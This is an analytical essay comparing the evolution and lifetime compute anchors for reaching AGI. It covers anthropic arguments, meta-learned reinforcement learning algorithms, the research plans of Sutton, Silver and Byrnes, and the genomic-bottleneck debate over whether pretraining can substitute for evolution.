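Ahuja and Schmidt replace the physical minimum energy per FLOP with the energy a human uses per FLOP. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by this figure. One version calculates the figure from all the food a person eats, and another from only the energy the brain uses. They treat the results as upper bounds because the average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than a joule in a human body.

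| Energy cost of a FLOP based on | Upper bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6×10^46 | 6×10^41 |
| A person's food | 2×10^40 | 2×10^37 |
| The brain's energy use | 6×10^40 | 9×10^37 |

They suggest replacing Cotra's 10^41 with 2×10^40, which is a small change. But the best guesses in the last two rows are less than a thousandth of Cotra's figure.

The upper bounds are uncertain because they seem to depend on a guess about how much of the Earth's absorbed sunlight to count. A person runs on about 100 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s each FLOP uses 10^-13 joules. A billion years of absorbed sunlight is 4×10^33 joules, enough for 4×10^46 FLOP rather than 2×10^40. Ahuja and Schmidt's figures therefore seem to count only about one joule in every two or three million. That may be a fair guess, since plants capture very little sunlight and nervous systems use very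 little of what plants capture, but it means the close match with Cotra's total is weak confirmation of that total. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that converting the Earth's energy into FLOP might be fundamentally flawed.

### Was evolution lucky?

Even a perfect count of evolution's computation would cover only one successful run, so Shulman and Bostrom ask how many runs fail. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so our existence isn't straightforward evidence that evolution produces intelligence easily. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million of these planets, a developer copying the process should expect to need about a million runs, which raises the anchor from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP.

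How much to worry about this depends partly on a dispute over how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, because under tails you would probably have had a higher number. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also favour possibilities in which more people exist. Tails gains a factor of 100 for having 100 times as many people, which cancels the first effect and makes heads and tails equally likely.

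SIA nearly removes the worry about luck. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so SIA favours that possibility by a factor of up to 10^1000, which outweighs nearly any evidence against it. SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because if evolution were that easy, intelligence would usually have appeared earlier than ours did, or aliens would have reached us first. The problem with SIA is that it leads to such strong conclusions from so little evidence. Under SIA, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must also be certain that they do.

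The worry remains under SSA, so Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that it doesn't undermine. Observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but they need not find it in others. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately, as did crows and elephants. This suggests that it is not extraordinarily hard for a fairly clever animal to evolve from one with a simple nervous system. But it doesn't rule out luck in the steps all these animals share, such as the origin of neurons, or in the final step to human ability, which only one lineage has taken.

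The timing of human evolution provides more evidence. Robin Hanson, an economist, compares evolution to someone with one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, where some of the locks would normally take much longer than an hour. In the rare cases where the person opens them all in time, each hard lock takes about equally long, however hard it is, and a similar amount of time is left at the end. The Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, so evolution can't have needed many hard steps. With seven, only 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as ours. Under this model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

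This limits the number of hard steps but not the difficulty of each. A step with odds of a trillion to one would leave the same evidence as one with odds of ten to one. The adjustment for AI depends on when the steps occurred, because a developer who starts with working neural networks doesn't have to repeat the evolution of the first neuron, however unlikely it was. Erdil argues on these grounds that the adjustment could be anywhere from zero to six orders of magnitude. On his reading of Hanson's model, the last hard step should have occurred about 300 million years ago, while the abilities that matter for general intelligence arose in the last ten million years. If that is right, no adjustment is needed.

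### Why the total could be far too high

Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection acted on unrelated contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems, and that mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many are needed to search for intelligence, and that luck often decides which animals survive. A developer could run smaller populations and test directly for the abilities wanted. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding such inefficiencies could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to narrow that down.

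Gradient methods also get much more information from each trial than natural selection does. In a model with a billion parameters, a single gradient gives the direction to adjust every one of them. Selection tests many random changes together, and the only feedback is how many offspring the animal leaves. Cotra's genome anchor gives a rough idea of the size of this advantage. As Epoch AI explains, it assumes a search like evolution's but with gradients, and its median is roughly 10^33 FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. The advantage shrinks when feedback is slow, however. A change to the way an animal learns may not benefit it for years, and a developer searching for a better learner has the same problem. For reasons like these, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn would cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%.

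Developers can also skip steps. They don't have to evolve a metabolism or start from a few dozen randomly connected neurons. The later steps took surprisingly little computation. Ten million people with brains of 10^15 FLOP/s, living for the six million years since the split from chimpanzees, would perform only about 2×10^36 FLOP, and the real figure is lower because most of our ancestors had smaller brains. A developer who started from a digital chimpanzee would need at most a fifty-thousandth of the full total, even without improving on natural selection, though nobody can do this. Some people argue that pretraining on human text already provides a comparable head start.

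### Byrnes's objection to the analogy

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes doubts that developers will run anything like evolution, where an automated search does the real design work and produces a learner whose workings its programmers don't understand. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves. In his preferred comparison, the human genome corresponds to the program's source code, a human life to the training run, and evolution to the engineers.

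He argues partly from history. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but didn't breed generations of flying machines. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms directly, even though those algorithms then find things no person could write down.

Byrnes argues that automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and very complicated. A program that recognises trucks in photographs is a good example, because it takes a fraction of a second to test and nobody could list all the ways a truck can look. Testing a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles behind it are usually simple enough for a person to think of. Byrnes accepts that developers will use automated search to tune the settings of an algorithm that people have designed, but he doesn't count that as evolution.

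If he is right, the evolution anchor measures a computation nobody will need to run, and the compute required falls towards that of one lifetime plus the researchers' experiments. But researchers would still have to find the simple principles, which can take a very long time, and we can't tell from his argument how long.

Byrnes also argued that, as far as he knew, no attempt to have machines design learning algorithms from scratch had produced state-of-the-art results, but some since have.

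### Machines that search for learning algorithms

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes the first attempt to have a machine find a complete update rule for reinforcement learning, the procedure that changes an agent based on its experience. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict how much reward it can expect and learn from errors in its predictions. In this case, the search had to discover both what the agent should predict and how it should use the predictions.

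Five years later, a DeepMind team that included Silver made the idea work at a larger scale (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). The team trained a population of agents in many environments at once. In the inner loop, each agent learned its task using the current rule, while in the outer loop the system adjusted the rule so the agents would earn more reward. The resulting predictions didn't match any standard quantity. Some identified large upcoming rewards, or moments when the agent was about to become less certain what to do.

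Disco57, a version of the rule, beat the existing human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari video games. Its average score was 13.86, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also worked on benchmarks not used in the search, including the dungeon game NetHack and the survival game Crafter. A second search over a more varied set of environments produced a stronger rule, Disco103. The transfer to new benchmarks matters more than the Atari score, because a rule that only worked on the games used to find it would be of little use for building a general learner.

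Later work has started from finished algorithms instead. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) has a language model propose changes to reinforcement-learning algorithms and keeps the ones that do well. It started from soft actor-critic, a standard human-designed algorithm, and improved the median score by about 40% across 17 simulated control tasks. The gains varied widely, with the score more than doubling for making a simulated cheetah run but rising by less than 1% for a walking four-legged robot. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the score rose from 5 to 1,825, but the spread across runs was just as large, so some runs probably still failed.

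Finding a reward in the first place remains hard. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested the DeepMind rule and three human-designed algorithms on a task that pays out only after a run of correct choices between two options. When the run is 16 choices long, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in 65,000 tries. On the harder versions, successes were too rare to rank the algorithms. The field is also young, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a severe lack of comparisons between methods of searching for learning algorithms.

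All these searches used a tiny fraction of the computation in the evolution estimate. Agents that play Atari games are far smaller than frontier language models, so DeepMind's search almost certainly used much less computation than Grok 4's training run, and the evolution total is 2×10^14 times larger than that run. The search could use so little because it only had to find the update rule. People supplied nearly everything else, including the neural networks, the gradient method, the environments and the rewards. These experiments are good evidence that an outer loop can improve on human designs with a modest amount of computation, but they provide little evidence about how much it would take to find a learner as good as a child's brain.

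The main uncertainty is how large each trial has to be. The total computation of an outer loop is the computation per trial multiplied by the number of trials, and the evolution anchor amounts to 10^17 trials of one human lifetime each. If a rule found with small agents also works in a learner the size of a brain, the trials can stay small and the search may add almost no computation to the final training run. If every trial has to be a full lifetime of 10^24 FLOP, a search with a million trials would take 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4, but 10^11 times less than the evolution anchor.

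## Which anchor fits each side of the dispute?

Someone who prefers experience to imitation could use either anchor. Suppose two developers both think language models are a dead end and side with Sutton against Patel. One has worked out how a child's brain learns and can write it down as a program. If her program is as efficient as the brain, she needs to run it for one lifetime, or about 10^24 FLOP. The other has no idea how brains learn, so he simulates natural selection until a good learner appears, which takes about 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's estimate. Both systems learn purely from experience, but his takes seventeen orders of magnitude more compute because he doesn't know which algorithm to run.

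The dispute is about where the data comes from, but the choice of anchor depends mostly on where the learning algorithm comes from. The lifetime anchor applies if people can design a learner as good as the brain, and the evolution anchor applies if only a blind search can find one. Neither fits well if a model starts by imitating people, because human data replaces part of what each anchor counts.

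Byrnes makes the most direct case for the lifetime anchor, yet he expects developers to train a brain-like learner mostly on videos, books and virtual environments, with fairly little practice in the physical world. People made nearly all of that training material, but the lifetime anchor still fits because the algorithm would work like the brain's.

Sutton, Javed, Silver and Patel don't place themselves on Cotra's scale, so matching them to an anchor takes some inference.

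### What the lifetime anchor assumes

Byrnes argues for the lifetime anchor on four assumptions:

1. Human intelligence has a learning algorithm at its core, along with a procedure for using what it has learned.
2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks. A new architecture for the same kind of network wouldn't count.
3. People could understand the algorithm, although nobody yet knows how it works.
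4. Someone will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI. For simplicity, Byrnes also supposes that no other approach gets there first.

He defends none of the four in that argument and says he doesn't exactly believe them. He claims only that if they hold, training could plausibly be cheap. When a critic told him that the third and fourth looked hardest to justify, he replied that he hadn't tried to justify them. His objection to the evolution analogy, that learning algorithms usually rest on simple principles, gives the third some support. The fourth is harder to defend because it requires the people working on brain-like learners to finish before everyone working on language models, who have far more money.

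Without the first assumption, much of human intelligence might be innate, and a lifetime of learning would reproduce only part of it. The second allows Byrnes to set aside Cotra's objection about the data requirements of existing networks. The fourth affects estimates of when AGI will arrive, but not of how much computation this route would take.

The third determines which anchor applies. If it is false, the brain's algorithm is a complicated set of special mechanisms that nobody could write down, and Byrnes accepts that developers would then have to search automatically through a huge space of complicated programs. He adds that the search might well find a learner very unlike the brain, so even the compute needed for one training run would be hard to predict. Reaching the estimate of 10^41 FLOP also requires the assumption, which Byrnes doesn't make, that the search would be no more efficient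 than natural selection.

### A learner that people design

Sutton is now counting on better design. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, a start-up run by the programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton as saying that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas".

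Sutton and Javed want an agent whose weights keep changing for as long as it runs. A language model's weights stay fixed once its developer releases it. Sequoia's interview with the two founders, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, explains why developers can't simply unfreeze them. Updating all of a network's weights after each new example damages what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed says that Cursor, a coding tool, gets around this by collecting data from many users and updating its model on a large batch. An agent with a single stream of experience has no such batch. Javed and Sutton propose two changes to the learning algorithm.

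The first is a separate step size for each weight. In ordinary training, the change to a weight is

change in weight *i* = −α × g*ᵢ*

where g*ᵢ* is the gradient (how fast the error rises as that weight increases) and α is a step size that all the weights share. Sutton would give each weight its own α*ᵢ* and have the system learn these values too. Most weights would end up with tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely disturb the knowledge they hold, while a few would remain free to change quickly. Common training methods such as Adam already scale the steps of each weight separately, but they go by the recent size of its gradients and don't check whether earlier changes turned out to help. Sutton's abstract for *The Oak Architecture* calls his approach online cross-validation. Roughly, each new moment of experience serves as a test of the earlier step sizes, and the system adjusts them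 according to the result.

The second change is a steady supply of new features, which are the patterns that units in a network respond to. Sutton told Sequoia that following gradients is too slow for finding them, because a gradient only moves a weight in a direction already known to help. He wants the agent to generate new units and test them. His group has published one algorithm that does this, continual backprop. It works like ordinary training, except that it keeps adding units with random weights, whereas a standard network has random weights only at the start. Further training shows which new units are useful.

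This resembles evolution only superficially. The Decoder reports that Oak Lab's agents should handle "variation, evaluation, and selection on their own", but such an agent selects among parts of its own network and learns within the same lifetime whether a part is useful. The search therefore belongs to the inner loop, and its computation is part of the training run. The outer loop is a few people in a lab, working from a research plan that Sutton and his colleagues published in 2022. The lifetime anchor is the closer match.

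It isn't a perfect match, though. Continual backprop is a modified way of training a deep network, so Byrnes's second assumption may not hold for Oak Lab's learner, in which case Cotra's worry about data requirements would apply again. Sutton says he takes animal learning as an inspiration but not a constraint, so nobody can assume that the result will be as sample-efficient as an animal.

The other difficulty is that evolution gives babies a head start. In the interview with Patel, Sutton says that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, that is, use what it learns in one situation to do better in others. He thinks existing networks generalise because researchers kept trying designs until they found one that did. Oak Lab's agent would have to learn how to generalise while learning about the world. Evolution has already done some of that work for babies, so a lifetime's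 computation may be too little for the first agent. Later agents would need much less computation, since Sutton expects people to copy a trained agent instead of raising each one from infancy.

In this programme, a model trained from scratch can still learn from human knowledge. Javed told Sequoia that developers couldn't add the new algorithms to an existing model, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge they protect. He would train a new foundation model (a large general-purpose network). But he doesn't object to pretraining it, provided it keeps learning afterwards, and he counts contact with human culture as part of an agent's experience. Sutton took a harder line with Patel, denying that a language model gives later learning anything to build on. Counting culture as experience also improves the fit with the lifetime anchor, because children grow up surrounded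 by culture too.

Much of the design is still missing. DeepMind's MuZero learned its own models of chess, Go and Atari games and planned with them, so Sutton goes too far when he says the field has no example of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself, such as the private concepts an athlete develops for parts of a movement. If he is right, the lifetime anchor estimates the compute needed for training with an algorithm that Oak Lab hopes to have, not with the ones it has now.

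### How much may the agent take from people?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the best-known statement of the experience side, Silver and Sutton (2025) are fairly relaxed about human data. They predict that agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience", and they want each agent to have a continuous stream of actions and observations that lasts for years. Language models have mostly handled short, separate conversations, carrying little over from one to the next. An agent with a stream could pursue long-term goals and correct itself along the way. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and activity for months and change its advice as trends emerged.

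They also want grounded rewards, which measure an action's effects in the world. Someone's opinion of a cake is grounded if they have eaten it, but not if they have only read the recipe. An agent that learns from an expert's predictions of how well its plans will work can't discover a plan that the expert underrates. An agent that designs materials could instead learn from the measured strength of the materials it makes.

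The lifetime anchor assumes that the learner already has rewards, as children do because evolution gave them pain, pleasure and curiosity. Silver and Sutton propose that people and machines supply an agent's rewards together. For a goal like getting fitter, a neural network would combine signals such as heart rate and hours of sleep into a reward, and gradually adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction. If that works, it would replace one of evolution's products with almost no computation. However, the method would have to keep working over an agent's whole life, and their essay only sketches it.

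The essay doesn't rule out starting from human data. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which was trained on about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The human proofs were only 0.1% of the total, but they may have contributed more than that share suggests, because without them the system might have had too few early successes to learn from. Neither anchor reduces its compute estimate to account for a start like this, and nobody knows how large the reduction should be. The kind of agent Silver and Sutton describe therefore fits neither anchor cleanly, even though nearly all its data comes from experience.

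In 2025 the two authors wrote that "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms" was already a strong enough foundation. They have since moved in different directions. A year later Sutton demanded a thorough reworking, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 statement unless "appropriately chosen" is read very broadly.

Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that people often saw him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic advocates because he argued that nothing else could take AI beyond human knowledge. His investors describe a stricter plan than the essay does. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of the venture capital firm Sequoia say the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with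 "No pre-training". Sequoia says it will do so "without relying on human data". EQT Ventures, another investor, hopes for a system that can rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology. Investors have reasons to make a plan sound bold, and Silver may be more flexible in practice.

Taken literally, this plan fits the lifetime anchor less well than Oak Lab's does. The anchor counts the computation in one brain, but a person learns a language from its speakers and mathematics from teachers. Sutton agreed with his interviewers at Sequoia that people 10,000 years ago had fundamentally the same brains as people now. They didn't build rockets, because rockets require knowledge accumulated over many lives. A system that had to rediscover all of that knowledge would repeat the work of a culture as well as the learning of a child.

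About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each performed a full lifetime's 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 10^35 FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude above one lifetime and six below the evolution anchor. This is probably far more than rediscovery would take, because most of those people died young or spent their lives relearning what others already knew, and machines can copy what they have learned. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play both games. But it had the rules and could play at great speed, and Silver and Sutton write that agents of that generation never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones.

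The company could avoid most of this cost by letting its agent meet people. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that this experience includes interacting with humans. An agent would need similar interaction to learn English, because the words are arbitrary and it couldn't discover them by experimenting alone. A superlearner without pretraining could still talk to people and read their books, which would put it in much the same position as a child.

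The source of Ineffable's algorithm is also less settled than Oak Lab's. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Junhyuk Oh will run the company's reinforcement learning work. Oh worked on the DeepMind search that found Disco57, and Kahn infers that Ineffable will use automated research too. People still supply most of the design for such a search, so it isn't blind. But the compute it needs depends on how large each trial has to be, so the total could fall almost anywhere between the anchors.

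### When imitation supplies the start

The imitation side can reasonably reject both anchors. Evolved brains produced all human text, and they did so after years of learning. A model that learns to predict the text gets some of the results without repeating either process. On this reading, developers don't need to run the outer loop or reproduce a childhood, and the relevant question is how much computation language models need to reach AGI. (Some researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and Dario Amodei, prefer to see pretraining as a partial substitute for evolution.)

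The closest of Cotra's anchors is then the short-horizon neural network, with a median of about 10^31 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. The horizon is how much experience a model must process before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts text gets that feedback from the very next word. Patel compares next-word prediction to a child trying to say a word and getting it wrong, and calls it reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Sutton rejects the comparison because the model learns from examples of what it should say, which ordinary life doesn't provide.

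The short horizon becomes harder to defend as training shifts from text to experience, which Patel himself expects to take up most of the computation in future. If the important skills are ones like running a company, where a decision's results may take months or years to appear, Cotra's long-horizon anchor would be the better guide. Its median is 10^38 FLOP, only three orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

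Temporal-difference learning, which comes from Sutton's own research, is a standard way to shorten the wait. An agent keeps a running prediction of its long-term success and learns whenever the prediction changes. A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that added confidence can reinforce the move long before the game ends. Sutton told Patel that the same method would work for someone spending ten years on a start-up. The method works well in board games. If it also works over years, the imitation side can keep an estimate near the short-horizon one even when most of the training is experience.

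All of Cotra's neural network anchors still base the size of the model on the brain. Someone who thinks that language models have little in common with brains could drop that step as well and forecast without any biological anchor, by extrapolating from how much the models' abilities have improved with training compute.

### The positions compared

Nobody in this dispute plans to run a blind search. The evolution anchor matters to them as a fallback, in case nobody can design a good learner or find one with a cleverer search, and human data can't make up for the lack of one. Rejecting language models is therefore poor grounds on its own for moving to 10^41 FLOP, because doing so also requires pessimism about human designers.

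The table gives the sources of algorithms and data as each position's proponents or investors describe them, except for machine search at Ineffable, which Kahn inferred. The last two columns are inferences from those descriptions, except for two of the anchors. Byrnes himself argues for the lifetime anchor, and Cotra defines the evolution anchor as a search like natural selection's.

| Position | Source of the algorithm | Source of the data | Fitting anchor | What would count against the fit |
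|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | People work out the brain's algorithm | Mostly videos, books and virtual environments | Lifetime | Neuroscientists find that the brain's learning depends on a great many special mechanisms with no simple principle behind them |
| Sutton and Javed at Oak Lab | People design it, and the agent learns its own step sizes and features | The agent's own stream, including contact with human culture | Lifetime, perhaps with extra for the missing head start | Their agents still need hundreds of lifetimes of experience to learn what a person learns in one |
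| Silver and Sutton | Researchers adapt existing methods | Some human data, then mostly experience | Neither | Agents do just as well, for about the same computation, without the human data |
| Silver's company, Ineffable | People, probably helped by machine search | The agent's own experience only | Between the two | One agent learns language and mathematics without human data, using about a lifetime's computation |
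| Patel | Researchers improve existing language models | Human text, then experience | Neither; use estimates for language models | Language models stop improving with more computation, and a different kind of learner overtakes them |
| Blind search (nobody in the dispute) | Simulated natural selection | Simulated lives | Evolution | A guided search finds a general learner with far less computation |

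## Can language-model pretraining stand in for evolution?

If pretraining gives a model what evolution gives a newborn animal, developers don't need the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks pretraining does this roughly. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), his response to Sutton's interview with Patel, he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

Karpathy's main example is a baby zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. A reinforcement-learning agent with random weights starts by acting at random, and a zebra that twitched its muscles at random couldn't run. Karpathy concludes that the zebra's brain starts with good connections, which evolution found and DNA encodes. An artificial network also has billions of parameters that need good starting values. Researchers won't rerun evolution to find them, but they can train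 the network to predict the huge number of documents on the internet, which adjusts all the parameters. Reinforcement learning can then start from those values instead of random ones.

At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on Universe, a project that skipped this step and trained agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he recalls that such agents mashed keys and stumbled around, earning rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of language models and get much better results.

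An invented example shows how much an agent's starting point can matter. Suppose a task takes 20 actions in a row, and only one of 100 possible actions works at each step. An agent acting at random succeeds once in 10^40 attempts. If the agent chooses correctly 80% of the time after pretraining, it succeeds about once in 90 attempts, which is often enough for it to learn from the rewards.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more cautious claim in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. He places both pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between human evolution and human learning. His reason is that a language model starts with random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. Training therefore has to supply some of what evolution provided as well as what a child learns.

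Pretraining falls between the two anchors in computation, but much closer to the lifetime anchor. Outsiders guess that pretraining the largest models of 2026 takes about 10^27 FLOP, which is three orders of magnitude above the unadjusted lifetime anchor and fourteen below the evolution anchor.

### How could text save so much computation?

To replace evolution completely, such a pretraining run would have to achieve the same result with a hundred-trillionth of the computation. Part of the difference arises because most of the computation in the evolution estimate took place in the nervous systems of tiny worms, and because each trial of natural selection yields very little information.

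Nearly everything that animals learn is also lost between generations. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes a generation of animals that together perform many billions of steps of learning and then die, so the next generation has to start again. The 10^41 FLOP includes all of this repeated learning, although the learning affects the genome only through its effect on the animals' offspring.

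Writing lets people learn something without repeating the work of discovering it. Mathematicians may take centuries to find a proof that a student can then read in an afternoon. Similarly, a model that predicts text well has to reproduce some of what the text's writers could do, such as following an argument or guessing what somebody in a story knows.

Pretraining on human text does save computation, but it might capture what people have learned rather than how they learn. Suppose a computer program can teach itself any board game and has published thousands of its chess games. Training a network to copy the moves would produce a strong chess player with very little computation. The network might still be hopeless at learning a new game, because the moves don't show how the program learns. Human text is a richer record than chess moves, since it includes textbooks, worked examples and people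 correcting their own mistakes. But it mostly records what people thought and did, not how their brains changed as they learned.

### The genome is too small to hold a trained network

The main objection, which Patel raised when Karpathy put the idea to him, is that a trained model's weights are the equivalent of an adult's brain, and nothing like that exists in a fertilised egg. Patel's later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, notes that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have handed down anything like a model's trained parameters. Patel thinks it more likely found good hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers) and good loss functions, which measure the errors that training tries to reduce. The equivalent of training the parameters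 happens during life.

The genome holds less information than Patel's 3 gigabytes, which is even less favourable to Karpathy. Patel's figure seems to allow a whole byte for each of the genome's three billion letters, but a letter holds only two bits, which gives Cotra's figure of 750 megabytes. The protein-coding part would fit in about 8 to 15 megabytes, but that is too strict a limit because some of the remaining DNA controls when and where genes are active, which matters a great deal in building a brain.

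The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this problem the genomic bottleneck. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimates how much information it would take to list the brain's wiring:

1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons. Picking out one of them as the target of a connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits.
2. With 10^14 connections, the full list takes 3.7×10^15 bits.
3. The genome holds about 6×10^9 bits, so it is too small by a factor of about 600,000, even if it did nothing but wire the brain.

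Storing the strengths of the connections would take even more space. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome of about 2×10^8 bits, which is more than enough to list its wiring. Its 302 neurons have about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

Karpathy conceded most of this, agreeing that DNA doesn't store the weights and that it must encode learning algorithms that take over after birth. But he describes himself as practical. He wants to build something useful, and he sees pretraining as the version of evolution that people know how to carry out.

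Patel's objection rules out a literal reading of the zebra example, in which DNA stores a trained network, but it doesn't rule out a strong head start. It also weakens the case for treating 10^41 FLOP as the computing power that intelligence requires. Evolution's useful output was at most 750 megabytes of DNA, so nearly all the computation went into finding something rather small, and a better search might need far less compute. Pretraining would have trouble finding it, because the internet contains the thoughts of people whose brains grew from the genome, but no readable account of how the genome builds a learner. Biologists have sequenced the genome, but nobody knows how to work out the brain's learning algorithm from it.

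### Newborn animals have working skills

Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate despite the bottleneck, and that the genome encodes rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. A single rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size.

Zador gives many examples of innate abilities. Spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' kind. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them. Even squirrels, Sutton's favourite illustration of learning from experience, can jump from tree to tree within months, which Zador thinks is too fast for a general-purpose learner starting from nothing.

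Six years before Karpathy's essay, Anthony Zador suggested that people might just as well call the supervised training of neural networks "supervised evolution", since it has to extract both what animals inherit and what they learn. Zador also named the genomic bottleneck, which Patel uses to argue against the claim that pretraining can stand in for evolution, even though Zador had proposed an early version of that claim.

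The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar reply to Patel in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He says evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits, and gives young children's talent for languages as one example.

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a small set of rules could produce a skilled network (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used a small network as a "genome" to generate the weights of a much larger one. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. In each round, they trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and used the weights it generated as the large network's next starting point.

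A genome of 1,973 parameters generated a network of 636,010 parameters for recognising handwritten digits. With no further training, that network recognised 94% of new digits, compared with 10% for a network with random weights and 98% for a fully trained one. With a genome of only 613 parameters, the untrained network still recognised 79%. For the video game BeamRider, the large network could start near its full performance even when its genome was about 3,500 times smaller.

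This is good evidence that a small genome can encode real skill. It doesn't show that a genome could do this for a human brain, whose wiring list is about 600,000 times too large to fit in the genome and whose abilities are far more varied. Very large networks may compress better, though, because the minimum size of a genome like this grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Follow-up work also suggests that the bottleneck favours simple wiring. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), modules that learned their weights directly were much more complex if they were added late in a sequence of tasks, while modules that got their weights from a genome stayed about equally simple throughout.

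### Did evolution mainly supply rewards?

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suspects instead that evolution put many loss functions and reward signals in the genome. He says in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone* that AI researchers have neglected these. The signals would train different brain regions and turn on at different ages, which would amount to a curriculum. Language models learn mostly from one simple signal, the error in predicting the next token.

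Marblestone relies heavily on Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone explains that the "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out a bit like a network with random weights. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth. It produces reflexes and sends the learning subsystem signals about what is good and bad.

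The difficult part is attaching fixed rewards to ideas that evolution never encountered. In the case of a fear of spiders, the steering subsystem's own crude vision makes a baby flinch when something small and dark skitters towards it. A predictor, which is a group of neurons in the learning subsystem, learns to anticipate the flinch from whatever else the brain has learned. Once the child has a concept of spiders, the predictor can use it, and eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" can trigger the fear. The genome only had to specify the flinch and the predictor. Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

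A system like this could easily fit in a genome. Patel observes that a reward function can take a single line of code. A thousand lines of 100 characters each would take up 100 kilobytes.

Some evidence supports the division. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes would expect the genome to use its limited space on these regions, because fixed circuits need distinctive cells that connect to each other without learning, while the cortex can repeat one pattern many times. Fruit flies also have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the learning centre. But a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells compute, and Marblestone admits that the theory is far from validated in its details.

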